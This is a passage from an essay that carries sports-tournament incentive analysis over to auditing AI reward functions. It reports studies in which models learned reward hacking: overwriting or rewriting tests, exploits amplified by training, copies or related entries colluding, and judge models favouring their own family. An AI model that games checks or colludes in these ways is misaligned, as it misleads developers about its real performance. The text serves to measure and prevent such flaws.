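| How much of the rule it covered | 480 of 500 tasks, with the 20 omissions listed |
| Who or what searched | Model and version, instructions, number of attempts, budget |
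| What the searcher could see | The scoring code, or only what an ordinary agent sees |
| Planted flaws found | 15 of 20, broken down by type |
| Errors in judging exploits | Misses about a third, so the rate is a lower bound |

The date belongs in the report too, because a search that was thorough with last year's models may be superficial with this year's.

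## Measuring how often a flaw pays and how much

One worked case proves that a tournament rule is flawed, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is. A rule that rewards losing in one tournament out of ten thousand fails the test just as a rule that rewards it in half of them does. The yes-or-no test also rejects most formats in common use. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, point out that letting only one team advance from each group, as Vong's theorem requires, would leave many teams with nothing to play for near the end. Organisers usually have to choose between flawed rules, so they need to know how often teams can benefit from each flaw and by how much.

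### Simulating the 2022 World Cup qualifiers

*Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (Csató, 2022) appears to be the first paper to make such a measurement for a sports tournament. It covers the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup, in which 55 teams played in ten groups. The ten group winners qualified, and the ten runners-up went into play-offs for three more places. Two more play-off places were awarded through the Nations League, an earlier UEFA competition. UEFA ranked the 14 Nations League group winners and gave these places to the two highest-ranked teams that had finished outside the top two in their qualifying groups.

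A low-ranked Nations League winner therefore benefited when a higher-ranked one finished in the top two of its qualifying group and no longer needed an extra place. The draw put Albania in the same group as Hungary, which ranked above it. Since Albania had little hope of finishing in the top two, it could reasonably plan to lose both matches to Hungary and try to win all the others.

Each run of Csató's simulation has four steps:

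1. Draw the groups from UEFA's six pots, following the official restrictions on which teams can meet.
2. Simulate every match, then work out the group tables and the two extra play-off teams.
3. Find the Nations League winner that just missed an extra place. If it shares a group with a team that got one, add 100 goals for that opponent in both of their matches.
4. Recalculate the table. If the opponent now finishes in the top two, its extra place passes to the team that lost on purpose, and the run counts as a case of profitable losing.

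The scores come from Elo ratings, which measure a team's strength and change after every match. The home team's expected share of a win is

W = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(home rating + 100 − away rating)/400)),

where the extra 100 points represent home advantage. For Albania (1,556) at home to Hungary (1,745), W is 0.37. A formula fitted to almost 30,000 international matches converts this into expected goals, about 1.17 for Albania and 1.41 for Hungary. The program then draws each side's goals from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of this kind. Albania wins 31 percent of these simulated matches, Hungary wins 42 percent, and the rest are draws.

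The 100 goals represent the deliberate defeat that would help the opponent most. They turn any result into a loss and settle every tie on goal difference in the opponent's favor, so if the opponent still misses the top two, no smaller defeat would have helped. All other results stay the same, as in the definition of manipulation.

Across 10 million simulation runs, about 1.4 percent of tournaments contained a team that would have gained by losing. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.004 percentage points here. This measures only the random error of the simulation, and more runs will not correct errors caused by inaccurate Elo ratings.

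Some teams face a much larger risk than the average. In 0.8 percent of all runs, Slovenia would have gained by losing to Hungary. The two teams had only about a 10 percent chance of being drawn into the same group, so the figure was about 8 percent once they had been. Csató counts a play-off place as a quarter of a World Cup place, because one team in four gets through, so an 8 percent chance of gaining a play-off place is worth 2 percentage points in Slovenia's probability of qualifying.

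These figures rely on hindsight, because the program uses the results of every match to check whether losing would have helped a team. A real team has to decide while other groups are still playing, so it would miss some opportunities to benefit from losing and might also lose deliberately without benefiting. Csató leaves modelling what a team knows before each match to later research.

Teams in different groups don't play each other, so Csató barred 14 pairs of Nations League winners from being drawn into the same group. The teams in each pair, such as Hungary and Slovenia, were close in the ranking and uncertain of a top-two finish. Wales and Armenia could still meet, because several other teams ranked between them and Armenia was unlikely to profit from a defeat. These restrictions cut the share of affected tournaments from 1.4 percent to less than 0.013 percent. Only Slovenia's and Montenegro's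 chances of qualifying changed by more than half a percentage point, and both teams probably gained from avoiding strong opponents. UEFA already barred some pairings for political and other reasons, so the remedy needed no new kind of rule.

Both versions of the draw fail the yes-or-no test, although one is over a hundred times less likely to produce the problem. Measuring that likelihood is not always practical. Csató and Ilyin gave only a yes-or-no verdict on the post-2024 Champions League rules, and noted that a simulation would be possible but difficult.

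### San Marino's reason to lose

UEFA used the same kind of rule in the qualifiers for the 2026 World Cup, with four extra places. San Marino had never won a World Cup qualifier, but it had won its Nations League group, although it ranked last among the group winners. FourFourTwo's *San Marino can qualify for the World Cup* (2025) explained that losing heavily to Romania could help San Marino reach the play-offs by lifting Romania to second place. Romania first had to beat Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Northern Ireland had to finish second in its group.

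Romania lost 3–1 in Bosnia on 15 November, which ended its hopes of second place (Romania Insider, *Romania loses 1–3 to Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2025). San Marino therefore no longer had a reason to lose. Three days later, San Marino scored in the second minute against Romania but lost 7–1 (Marica, *Romania ends World Cup qualifiers with 7–1 win against San Marino*, 2025). Northern Ireland also finished outside the top two.

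San Marino would almost certainly have lost anyway, so a deliberate defeat would have changed little. Similarly, *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups* (2025) argues that matches in which a team has nothing at stake harm the organiser more when that team is strong, because a weak team would probably have lost anyway. An audit should therefore measure both how often a flaw arises and how much damage it does.

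### Matches with nothing at stake

Even if no team can benefit from losing, the last round can contain matches that neither team needs to win. In older classifications, a team was indifferent only if no remaining result could affect what it got. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports*, instead simulate the other matches to estimate each team's chance of a prize, such as qualification, after a win, a goalless draw and a defeat. Let G be how much a win raises that chance compared with a draw, and L how much a defeat lowers it. The team is indifferent if neither G nor L exceeds 2 percentage points. Otherwise, it has reason to defend if L is clearly larger than G, and to attack if not.

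Combining the two teams' incentives gives six types of match. In an unimportant match, both teams are indifferent. In a defensive match, both have more to lose than to gain, so a draw suits them and they may be tempted to arrange one. Borac Banja Luka against Omonia, in the last round of the 2024/25 Conference League (UEFA's third-tier club competition), was defensive:

| Chance of staying in the competition | After a 1–0 win | After a 0–0 draw | After a 0–1 defeat | G | L |
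|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borac | 100% | 100% | 49.7% | 0 | 50.3 |
| Omonia | 100% | 98.0% | 29.5% | 2.0 | 68.5 |

The match ended 0–0, which isn't evidence of an arrangement, since two cautious teams could easily produce the same score. The older classification would not have flagged the match, because a draw still left Omonia with a 2 percent chance of elimination.

Csató and Gyimesi applied the model to two recent reforms:

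| Share of last-round matches | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| UEFA club competitions: unimportant | 17% in the most balanced group, about double in a very unbalanced one | Below 11% |
| UEFA club competitions: defensive | About 2% in a balanced group | 6–8% |
| World Cup: unimportant | Below 20% | Almost 40% |
| World Cup: defensive | About 3% | About 4.7% |

The club reform replaced groups of four with a single league table of 36 teams. This made pointless matches rarer but matches that invite a draw more common, so an organiser has to decide which matters more. At the World Cup, both kinds of match became more common. If each of the 24 matches in the last round has a 4.7 percent chance of being defensive, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will be. Matches in which both teams should attack became much more common in both competitions.

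The 2026 World Cup changed three rules at once, so Csató and Gyimesi introduced them one at a time in the simulation. Expanding from 32 to 48 teams made about an eighth of last-round matches unimportant instead of contests between an attacking and a defending side. Letting the best third-placed teams through mainly produced more matches that both sides needed to win. Using head-to-head results to break ties added another 5.6 percentage points of unimportant matches. An auditor can test a reward function the same way, adding one term at a time and measuring again, although the share attributed to each term may depend on the order in which the terms are added.

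Raising the threshold for indifference from 0 to 5 percent more than doubled the share of unimportant matches in the new club format, but it did not change which format had more defensive matches. The comparison between formats is therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### Measuring a flaw in a reward function

The method is easy to apply to a fixed policy. The auditor samples tasks, records the policy's ordinary attempts, replaces each attempt with a worse behaviour from a list, and scores the task again. The replacement plays the same role as the 100 goals in the tournament method. The auditor then knows the share of tasks on which the worse behaviour scores higher, and by how much on each.

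A second rate is how often the policy actually exploits the flaw. Csató measures only how often a team could gain by losing, not whether it would take the opportunity. For an AI agent, the two rates can differ greatly. If every task in a coding benchmark lets the agent overwrite the tests, the opportunity exists in every attempt, even if the agent takes it only once in a thousand.

In sport, opportunities to exploit a flaw arise mostly by chance. Slovenia couldn't choose its group or decide the results in the other nine, and San Marino depended on how Romania and Northern Ireland did. Csató and Gyimesi assume that teams don't allow for changes in one another's behaviour, which they list as a limitation of their model. For a tournament held every few years, a simulation of ordinary play is still a reasonable guide to how often the opportunity will arise.

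Training breaks that assumption, because it makes whatever pays more frequent. A rate measured under ordinary behaviour can therefore badly understate the risk.

### How training multiplies a rare behaviour

Developers often train a language model with a penalty for drifting away from its starting policy. Suppose an exploit has probability p under the starting policy and earns g more reward than everything else the policy does. If training raises its probability to q, the average gain in reward is about qg. The usual measure of drift, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is

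D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Training tries to maximise qg − βD, where β sets the price of drift. At the maximum, a small further increase in q adds as much penalty as reward:

g = β [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))].

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(g/β).

The odds of the exploit are its starting odds multiplied by exp(g/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, derives the same formula for the ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs.

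Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of 0.001 and a gain of 1, and β is 0.1. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.001/0.999 by exp(10), which is about 22,026, gives final odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of about 96 percent. The policy's reward rises by 0.96, and its drift penalty is 0.64.

| β | Final probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Final probability, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
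|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Rarity gives little protection against an exploit. The exploit makes up half of the policy's behaviour once g reaches β ln((1 − p)/p), or 0.69 in the first example. Making it ten times rarer at the start raises that threshold by only β ln 10, or 0.23. A quick check could also miss the exploit, because a policy that uses it once in a thousand attempts on average has a 37 percent chance of never using it in 1,000 attempts.

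Developers sometimes reset the reference after each round of training, so that the next round penalises drift only from where the last one ended. This compounds the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with β/k. With β = 0.5, our exploit would rise from 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent after one round and to 96 percent after five. In that paper's experiments, the two methods matched on the reward used in training, but resets gave higher true quality than a lower β.

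### Where the formula goes wrong

The 96 percent figure assumes that the policy has no other way to earn the reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) stress in *Wrong the Same Way* that behaviours with equal rewards keep their original relative odds at the optimum. Suppose the policy solves a task honestly 30 percent of the time, for the same reward as the exploit. Optimisation multiplies the weight of both behaviours by 22,026, so the exploit ends at about 0.3 percent. If the policy solves the task honestly only once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit ends at about 87 percent. The auditor should therefore measure frequency and gain separately for easy and hard tasks, much as Slovenia's risk must be calculated separately for the draws that put it with Hungary.

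Real training also departs from the optimum. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of rewarded answers, averaged over the problems, and the formula predicts no change in that share. It fell to 2.5 percent when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, but averaged 16 percent, with a standard error of 5 points, when the checker accepted the same one for all 64. In the second case, tripling the size of the training steps raised the share to about 60 points above its starting value.

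The formula gives a useful first estimate, but an auditor can't treat it as a forecast, because all the problems share the same network. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer elsewhere, and each problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to. This adds to the danger of an exploit that works on every task, such as overwriting the tests.

An exploit also has to turn up in training before it can be reinforced. The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so a response that starts at zero stays there, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, as β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting policy can already produce. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but it may be too small for the text to be sampled in training. Suppose an exploit starts at a probability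 of one in 100 million, with a gain of 1 and β = 0.05. The formula predicts a final probability of 83 percent, yet 100,000 attempts from the starting policy would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including the exploit even once. The exploit could still become reachable in stages, if training first reinforces some related behaviour that makes it more likely.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reachability matters. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also earn the reward by rewriting the tests or the problem. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the others preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which cheated. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but one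 ended with a cheating rate of 96.3 percent, while another, Llama-3.1-8B, stayed near zero.

The cheating examples entered the training data because the filter kept everything that passed the tests. An auditor who measured only how often the model cheated before reinforcement learning would have found almost no cheating, whether or not the data included those examples. A better check of reachability includes searching the training data for the exploit and training a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether the copy learns to use it.

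### Simulating the training run

In *SimHack*, the closest AI counterpart to Csató's simulation, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with two known loopholes. They found that hacking did not always take over sooner in runs where it was more common at the start. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task also made a difference, and even runs with identical settings varied.

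The simulator tracks three probabilities for each task, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, instead of modeling the network's weights. It samples some attempts, updates the probabilities using patterns learned from earlier runs, and repeats. It predicts the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted when hacking would begin under eight unseen training plans on a model with 4 billion. The typical error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five actual runs of each plan. They also used the simulator to choose an order of tasks that delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 percent. Arranging the tasks from easy to hard made hacking worse.

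An auditor could use little compute to compare training plans in such a simulator, as Csató compared two versions of the draw. But the simulator needs earlier runs in which a detector caught the hack, so it can't estimate the risk from a loophole that nobody has found.

### What to report

An auditor should report four quantities for each flaw: its frequency before optimisation, the gain per use, its reachability, and its frequency under a policy optimised to exploit it. Measuring the last requires an experiment in which the auditor trains a copy of the policy on tasks where using the flaw increases the reward, then counts how often the copy uses it.

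*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows why testing models only after ordinary training is not enough, because training that rewards hacking can reverse which model hacks more. It tested models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems whose tests conflict with the stated task. A model that had been taught a set of assigned rules hacked 0.5 percent of the time after standard coding training and 52 percent of the time after training that rewarded hacking. For a model taught rules grounded in values, the rates were 6.4 and 13 percent.

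The figures can reverse an auditor's priorities. In this invented example, both flaws occur on tasks where the policy otherwise earns nothing, and β is 0.1:

| | Padding the answer | Overwriting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency before optimisation | 2% | 0.01% |
| Gain per use | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Expected uses in the first 100,000 training attempts, before any learning | 2,000 | 10 |
| Frequency predicted by the formula | 5% | 94% |
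| Frequency measured after training to exploit the flaw | 6% | 88% |

Before training, padding is 200 times as common as overwriting the tests and adds about 17 times as much undeserved reward overall, but after training, overwriting the tests is by far the larger problem.

The auditor should report each frequency with its standard error and the number of attempts. For the gain, the auditor should report the range across tasks as well as the average, because the exponential gives large gains far more weight than small ones. If the trained copy never uses the flaw, the auditor should state how long the copy was trained and whether it had seen any examples of cheating, since longer training or a few examples might change the result.

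## Flaws that need two participants

Each test so far changes one participant's result and checks whether that participant gains. A rule can pass those tests and still give two participants a reason to arrange a result between them that benefits them both and harms someone else.

The best-known case is West Germany against Austria at the 1982 World Cup, which fans remember as the "disgrace of Gijón". It was the last match in a group from which two teams would advance. Algeria, the third team in contention, had played its final match the day before.

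| Result | West Germany | Austria | Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria wins or draws | Out | Through | Through |
| West Germany wins by one or two goals | Through | Through | Out |
| West Germany wins by more | Through | Out | Through |

West Germany scored after ten minutes and won 1–0. According to Csató, there were few serious attempts to attack in the remaining 80 minutes. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, note that nobody formally investigated the match, although many fans were sure the teams had agreed the result beforehand.

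Conceding a goal could never improve the conceding team's own position, so this match passes the one-team test. But at 0–0, Austria could let in a goal at no cost to itself and take West Germany through. To catch this, an auditor can add the two teams' allocations together. Let V′ be a set of results that differs from V only in the score between x and y. The pair can gain if, for some V and V′,

R(V, x) + R(V, y) < R(V′, x) + R(V′, y).

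If a team gets 2 for qualifying and 0 for going out, a goalless draw gave West Germany and Austria a combined score of 2, and a narrow West German win gave them 4. Adding the scores assumes that each team values the other's qualification as much as its own, which most rivals don't. In 1982 this assumption made no difference, because neither team had to give anything up for the other to qualify.

FIFA has since made the last two matches in each group kick off together, but two teams can still want the same result. When Austria met Algeria at the 2026 World Cup, a draw would send both through. If either lost, Iran would advance in its place. According to AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup* (2026), Algeria looked content to run out the clock at 2–2. Then its captain scored in stoppage time, and Austria needed an equaliser moments later to survive. The draw suited both teams,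 but the late goals make it hard to call the match arranged.

### A match that neither team could afford to win

In April 2016, Iceland played Greece in the last round of a qualifying group for the European Under-17 Championship. France had six points, Austria two, and Greece and Iceland one each. The eight group winners and seven of the eight runners-up would qualify. The organisers ranked the runners-up without counting their matches against fourth-placed teams. To qualify, the runner-up in this group needed a better record than Poland, which had one point, one goal scored and two conceded.

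Greece and Iceland had each lost 1–0 to France and drawn 0–0 with Austria. If Austria avoided defeat against France in the other match, both were out. If France won, everything depended on their own score:

| Iceland against Greece | Record of the group's runner-up after the discard | Compared with Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Either team wins | 1 point, goals 0–1 | Behind |
| 0–0 | 1 point, goals 0–1 | Behind |
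| 1–1 | 1 point, goals 1–2 | Level, so disciplinary records decide |
| 2–2 or a higher draw | 1 point, at least 2 goals scored | Ahead |

A winner would finish second, but the loser would finish fourth, so the organisers would discard the win. After a scoring draw, Austria would finish fourth, so the draw would count. Only one of the two teams could then take second place, on disciplinary points or by lot. Csató points out that once the score reached 2–2, what remained for each team was to try to get its opponents booked. They could also stop playing and wait for the coin toss.

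Csató calls this forced collusion, meaning that neither team can gain by scoring again and each might lose by it. Unlike the Gijón match, this case also fails the one-team test, since a team leading 3–2 could improve its chances by conceding. An auditor who had checked the discard rule would already have found the flaw. The second team makes the flaw worse because neither side has a reason to stop the manipulation, whereas Grenada had a reason to stop Barbados.

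### Groups of three

In 2017, FIFA planned to open the 2026 World Cup with 16 groups of three teams, and two teams from each group would advance. In every group, one team (A) would finish its matches before the other two (B and C) played each other. In *Risk of Collusion*, Guyon (2018) worked out when B and C could choose a score that eliminated A.

Suppose A loses 2–0 to C and beats B 1–0. If C then wins or draws the last match, against B, C finishes first and A second. If C loses 1–0 instead, all three teams have three points, with goal differences of +1 for C, 0 for B and −1 for A. C still wins the group, but B advances instead of A. Guyon calls this an aggravated risk, because C can help B without even giving up first place.

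For three equal teams, suppose each side has a 3/8 chance of winning a match and the chance of a draw is 1/4. Guyon also assumes that a team with one win and one defeat has a 60 percent chance of a goal difference of zero or below.

| A's two results | Chance | Can B and C eliminate A? |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins, or a win and a draw | 33% | No |
| A win and a defeat, goal difference above zero | 11% | No |
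| A win and a defeat, goal difference zero or below | 17% | Yes |
| A draw and a defeat | 19% | Yes |
| Two draws | 6% | Yes |
| Two defeats | 14% | A is already out |

The risk in one group is therefore 42 percent, and with 16 such groups at least one opportunity is almost certain. Real groups are less balanced. In Guyon's example of a group with a strong, a middling and a weak team, the risk was about 15 percent if the strongest team played the first two matches and about 50 percent otherwise. Even with the better schedule, the chance that at least one of the 16 groups would be affected was more than 90 percent. Guyon says the win probabilities behind these figures are illustrative, so the figures indicate the scale of the problem and how much the schedule matters.

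FIFA considered banning draws. In Guyon's example, settling drawn matches on penalties, with three points for the winner, would have cut the risk of collusion from about 15 to 10 percent under the better schedule. It would also have created a new form of collusion, in which a team sure of first place deliberately loses the shoot-out to choose which team is eliminated.

*A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments* (2023) finds that the chance that some last-day result guarantees both teams in a match a place is 50.2 percent in groups of three and 12.2 percent in groups of four, the size FIFA eventually chose. Tie-breaks matter as well. At the 2004 European Championship, a 2–2 draw between Denmark and Sweden was certain to eliminate Italy, which Guyon attributes to UEFA's use of head-to-head results to separate level teams. The match ended 2–2, although both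 sides seemed to be trying to win.

### Three teams in a circle

For a large class of rules, better design can't remove every such opportunity, and the proof needs only three teams.

The theory uses a simplified tournament in which every team plays every other team once, there are no draws, and one team wins the title. Here, a tournament rule takes the full set of results T and gives each team i a probability r_i(T) of winning the title, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If the rule involves no chance, each probability is 0 or 1. A Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory, is a team that beats all the others. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if such a team always wins the title, and few organisers would accept a rule that isn't.

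Two teams, i and j, manipulate the tournament by reversing the result of their own match, which changes T to T′. Their gain is

[r_i(T′) + r_j(T′)] − [r_i(T) + r_j(T)].

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If C deliberately loses to A, A has beaten everyone and must win the title. The probability that A or C wins rises from r_A + r_C to 1, so together they gain r_B, the chance that B had before. In the same way, A and B can gain r_C, and B and C can gain r_A. These three gains add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. Adding teams that lose to all three extends the argument to any larger number of teams.

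Every Condorcet-consistent rule lets some pair of teams, in some tournament, add at least 1/3 to their combined probability of winning the title by fixing their match. *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?* (Schvartzman, 2024) describes a rule that avoids this by giving up Condorcet consistency. It amounts to picking one match at random and giving the title to its winner. Reversing the match between two partners then moves a fixed amount of probability from one to the other and leaves their total unchanged. But with eight teams there are 28 matches, so a team that won all seven of its matches would take the title only a quarter of the time.

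### A rule that reaches the limit

Schneider and colleagues proved that in a knockout with a completely random draw, fixing the match between two teams never raises their combined chance of winning the title by more than 1/3. A knockout with three teams can reach this limit. One team, chosen at random, goes straight to the final. In the circle above, the team that would beat it always loses the first match, so the waiting team wins the title and each team has a 1/3 chance. If C throws its match against A, A wins whatever the draw, and the pair's chance rises from 2/3 to 1.

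The general proof counts brackets. Suppose j would beat i but considers throwing the match. This can help the pair only in a bracket where the two meet and j, after winning, would lose to a later opponent. Call the last such opponent k. Swapping i's section of the bracket with k's makes j lose to k before it can meet i, so throwing the match has no effect. Swapping j's section with k's gives another bracket where throwing can't help, because if j reaches i, it wins the title anyway. With some further swaps to avoid counting any bracket twice, each bracket where throwing helps has two of its own where it doesn't, so throwing can help in at most a third of all brackets.

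A league table does much worse. Suppose five teams are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two. All have two wins, so whatever the tie-break, some pair of neighbours has at most a 2/5 chance of the title between them. If the neighbour that would have won their match loses it on purpose, the other has three wins and takes the title outright, which raises the pair's combined chance by at least 3/5. With 21 teams, the same construction gives a gain of at least 19/21, or about 90 percentage points.

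These are worst cases in which everyone knows every result in advance. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, assume instead that no team has more than a 1/2 + ε chance of winning any match. The best achievable limit on a pair's gain is then

ε/3 + 2ε²/3.

The limit is 1/3 if results are certain (ε = 1/2) and 0.04 if no team has more than a 60 percent chance of winning any match (ε = 0.1). The random knockout achieves this limit, and so does Randomized Death Match, which repeatedly picks two surviving teams at random and eliminates the loser.

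### Several prizes, and partners who want to win

Most competitions reward more than first place. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes* (Dale, Fielding and colleagues, 2022) studies a rule that ranks every team. The rule picks a team at random, places the teams that beat it above and the teams that lost to it below, then repeats this within each part. If the prizes lie between 0 and 1 and never increase down the ranking, no pair of teams can raise its expected combined prize by more than 1/3. If the prizes also fall in equal steps from 1 to 0, no group of any size can gain.

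In the circle of three, with prizes of 1, 1/2 and 0, each team expects 1/2, so A and C together expect 1. If C throws its match to A, the ranking is always A, B, C. A then receives 1 and C receives nothing, so their total is still 1. With a single prize of 1, the same throw raises their expected total from 2/3 to 1. Paying only the winner therefore creates a temptation to throw matches that a more even list of prizes can remove, at least under this rule.

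The sums above also assume that a team will give up its own chance whenever its partner gains more. *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* introduces a selfishness parameter, λ. A team throws a match only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times the team's own loss, so the partner must gain more than (1 + λ) times what the team loses. At λ = 0, the team cares only about the pair's combined chance.

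The circle also gives a lower limit on λ. When C throws to A, C loses r_C and A gains 1 − r_A, so the rule deters the throw only if 1 − r_A ≤ (1 + λ)r_C. Adding the matching conditions for the other two throws gives 2 ≤ 1 + λ, so no Condorcet-consistent rule can deter every pair if λ is below 1. At λ = 1, each team values its own chance twice as much as its partner's. The paper's computer searches found Condorcet-consistent rules that deter every pair at this level for up to six teams, but it is not known whether such a rule exists for every number of teams.

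*How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, September 2026) compares three ways to measure how well a rule resists manipulation by pairs of teams. All the rules in this table are Condorcet-consistent, and under them no team can gain by losing on purpose without a partner.

| Measure | Limit for any Condorcet-consistent rule | Best rule known |
|---|---|---|
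| Most that a pair can add to its chance | 1/3 | 1/3 (random knockout, Randomized Death Match) |
| Most that a pair can multiply its chance by | 3/2 | 3/2 (Randomized Death Match) |
| Selfishness λ needed to deter every pair | 1 | 2 (a new rule) |

The random knockout does badly on the second measure because it can give a chance to a pair that had none. On the third measure, the best previous rule needed λ = 11. The new rule scores each team on its wins and the strength of the teams it beat. It then gives a bonus to any team that beat an otherwise undefeated rival, so that this team has more to lose by throwing the match.

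Ding and colleagues also prove that a guarantee at λ limits a completely selfless pair's added chance to λ/(1 + λ). This limit is 2/3 for the new rule, twice the limit for Randomized Death Match. The better choice therefore depends on the partners. Two rival clubs might be selfish enough for the new rule to deter them, but two entries with the same owner may not be selfish at all. Schvartzman suggests that selfishness may be why collusion is rare in high-stakes sport.

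### Which AI systems have a partner

An auditor can skip this step for a single policy scored on fixed tasks, because the policy has no partner to collude with. The step is relevant when another learner, entrant or model can affect the score.

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself. If the reward is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, the two copies always share 1 point, and no arrangement between them can increase that total. With football's 3, 1 and 0, they share 2 points after a draw and 3 after a decisive result. Copies that took turns winning would average 1.5 points each per match, against 1 for copies that always drew. An auditor can check for this flaw by adding both sides' rewards, including any smaller terms, for every way a match can end. A bonus for each captured piece, for example, could reward two copies for exchanging pieces to no purpose.

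Training can find such an arrangement if it maximises the copies' total reward, because the arrangement is then a better policy. If each copy learns only from its own reward, the copy whose turn it is to lose would do better by winning, so the arrangement is less stable unless the copies can remember and respond to earlier matches.

The same calculation applies to different learners trained together. Suppose one model writes exercises, another solves them, and both earn a point for each correct solution. Trivial exercises then give both models the highest reward, and only the developer, who wanted a better solver, is worse off. Because neither model's behaviour looks wrong in isolation, the auditor's list of worse behaviour has to include pairs of joint behaviours, such as "easy exercises, all solved" ranked below "hard exercises, half solved".

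Two entries from one developer are the obvious partners on leaderboards built from head-to-head matches. If both start with an Elo rating of 1,500, and each match moves the ratings by 32 times the difference between the actual and the expected result, an entry that loses five matches in a row to the other falls by about 67 points and the winner rises by the same amount. Their combined rating is unchanged, but the developer gains if only the top entry attracts attention.

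This requires the entries to recognise each other, which they could do through an agreed sequence of opening moves. Recognition is much harder when two models answer the same question separately and a judge picks the better answer, because neither model can identify its opponent. An auditor should establish what each entry can observe about its opponent, then compare how related entries play against each other with how they play against unrelated ones.

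### Gaining rank by harming an opponent

The opposite problem arises when a participant can gain by making others earn less. Caspar Oesterheld describes it in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which concerns tournaments between programs that play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players can do well in these games by cooperating, and the organiser wants to find strategies that earn a lot. Entrants can still have a reason to lower each other's earnings, because prizes and prestige usually go to the top of the ranking.

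Suppose X has 290 points and Y has 300, and X can destroy 100 of Y's points by giving up 1 of its own. If X is rewarded according to its own points, it has no reason to do this. If only rank matters, X should do it, because it then leads by 289 to 200. Their combined score falls by 101 points, so a test for joint gains would miss the flaw. The auditor has to look separately for actions that lower both participants' scores but raise one participant's rank.

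With two entrants, every point one loses helps the other. In a large field, harming a random opponent helps less, since that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But Oesterheld notes that if only two entrants can realistically win and they can recognise each other, their matches are again zero-sum. Oesterheld expects the effect to be small in the simple games that most past tournaments used, because these offer few ways to harm an opponent without losing much oneself, and larger in more complex environments.

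The remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays everyone in the other group and nobody in its own, and the organiser ranks each group separately. No entrant is then ranked against anyone it plays, so an opponent's loss can't improve its position.

Splitting the field provides less information about each entrant. In a field of 40, an even split reduces each entrant's opponents from 39 to 20. If the opponents are a random sample of possible strategies, the standard error of an entrant's average score grows by a factor of √(39/20), or about 1.4. Playing more games against the same 20 reduces the effect of luck within each pairing but doesn't show how the entrant would do against other strategies.

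The split also works only while people keep the two rankings separate. An outsider could merge them, or rerun published programs as a single tournament, and if the combined ranking brought prestige, the incentive to harm opponents would return. Publishing each group's order without the scores would make merging harder, but it would also hide how close the second-best strategy came to the best.

Collusion is still possible after spite is removed. If one developer has entries in opposite groups, one can deliberately lose to the other without helping a direct rival. Placing related entries in the same group prevents this, because entries in the same group never play each other.

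### When the judge is a participant

Models increasingly grade other models' work, and a grader can have an interest in the result. Oesterheld draws a parallel with academic peer review, where a reviewer who has also submitted a paper may gain by marking down a competing one. A leaderboard on which entrants grade one another has the same flaw. The remedy in both cases is to bar participants from grading work they compete against.

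A judge that gains nothing can still distort a ranking if it favours its own answers or those of a related model, such as another version from the same developer. This can happen without either model intending it. If the two models learned from similar data, the judge may prefer a familiar style or accept a mistake it would have made itself.

A related judge may give a model a high score out of favouritism or because the model is better. An auditor can separate the two explanations by having both models judge the same answers. Suppose models M and N answer the same 400 questions, and each then picks the better answer to every question, with names hidden and the order shuffled. If M picks its own answer 60 percent of the time and N picks M's answer 45 percent of the time, the quality of the answers can't explain the 15-point gap, because both models judged the same answers. The standard error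 of the gap is about 3.5 points if the auditor treats the two sets of verdicts as independent.

The gap doesn't show which judge is at fault, or whether both are. To find out, the auditor needs to test both judges on questions with known answers and count how often each accepts a wrong answer from its own family and from the other. Repeating the test with all the answers rewritten in one neutral style would show how much of the gap comes from style. Rewriting wouldn't remove shared mistakes, so the auditor should also include a judge from an unrelated developer.

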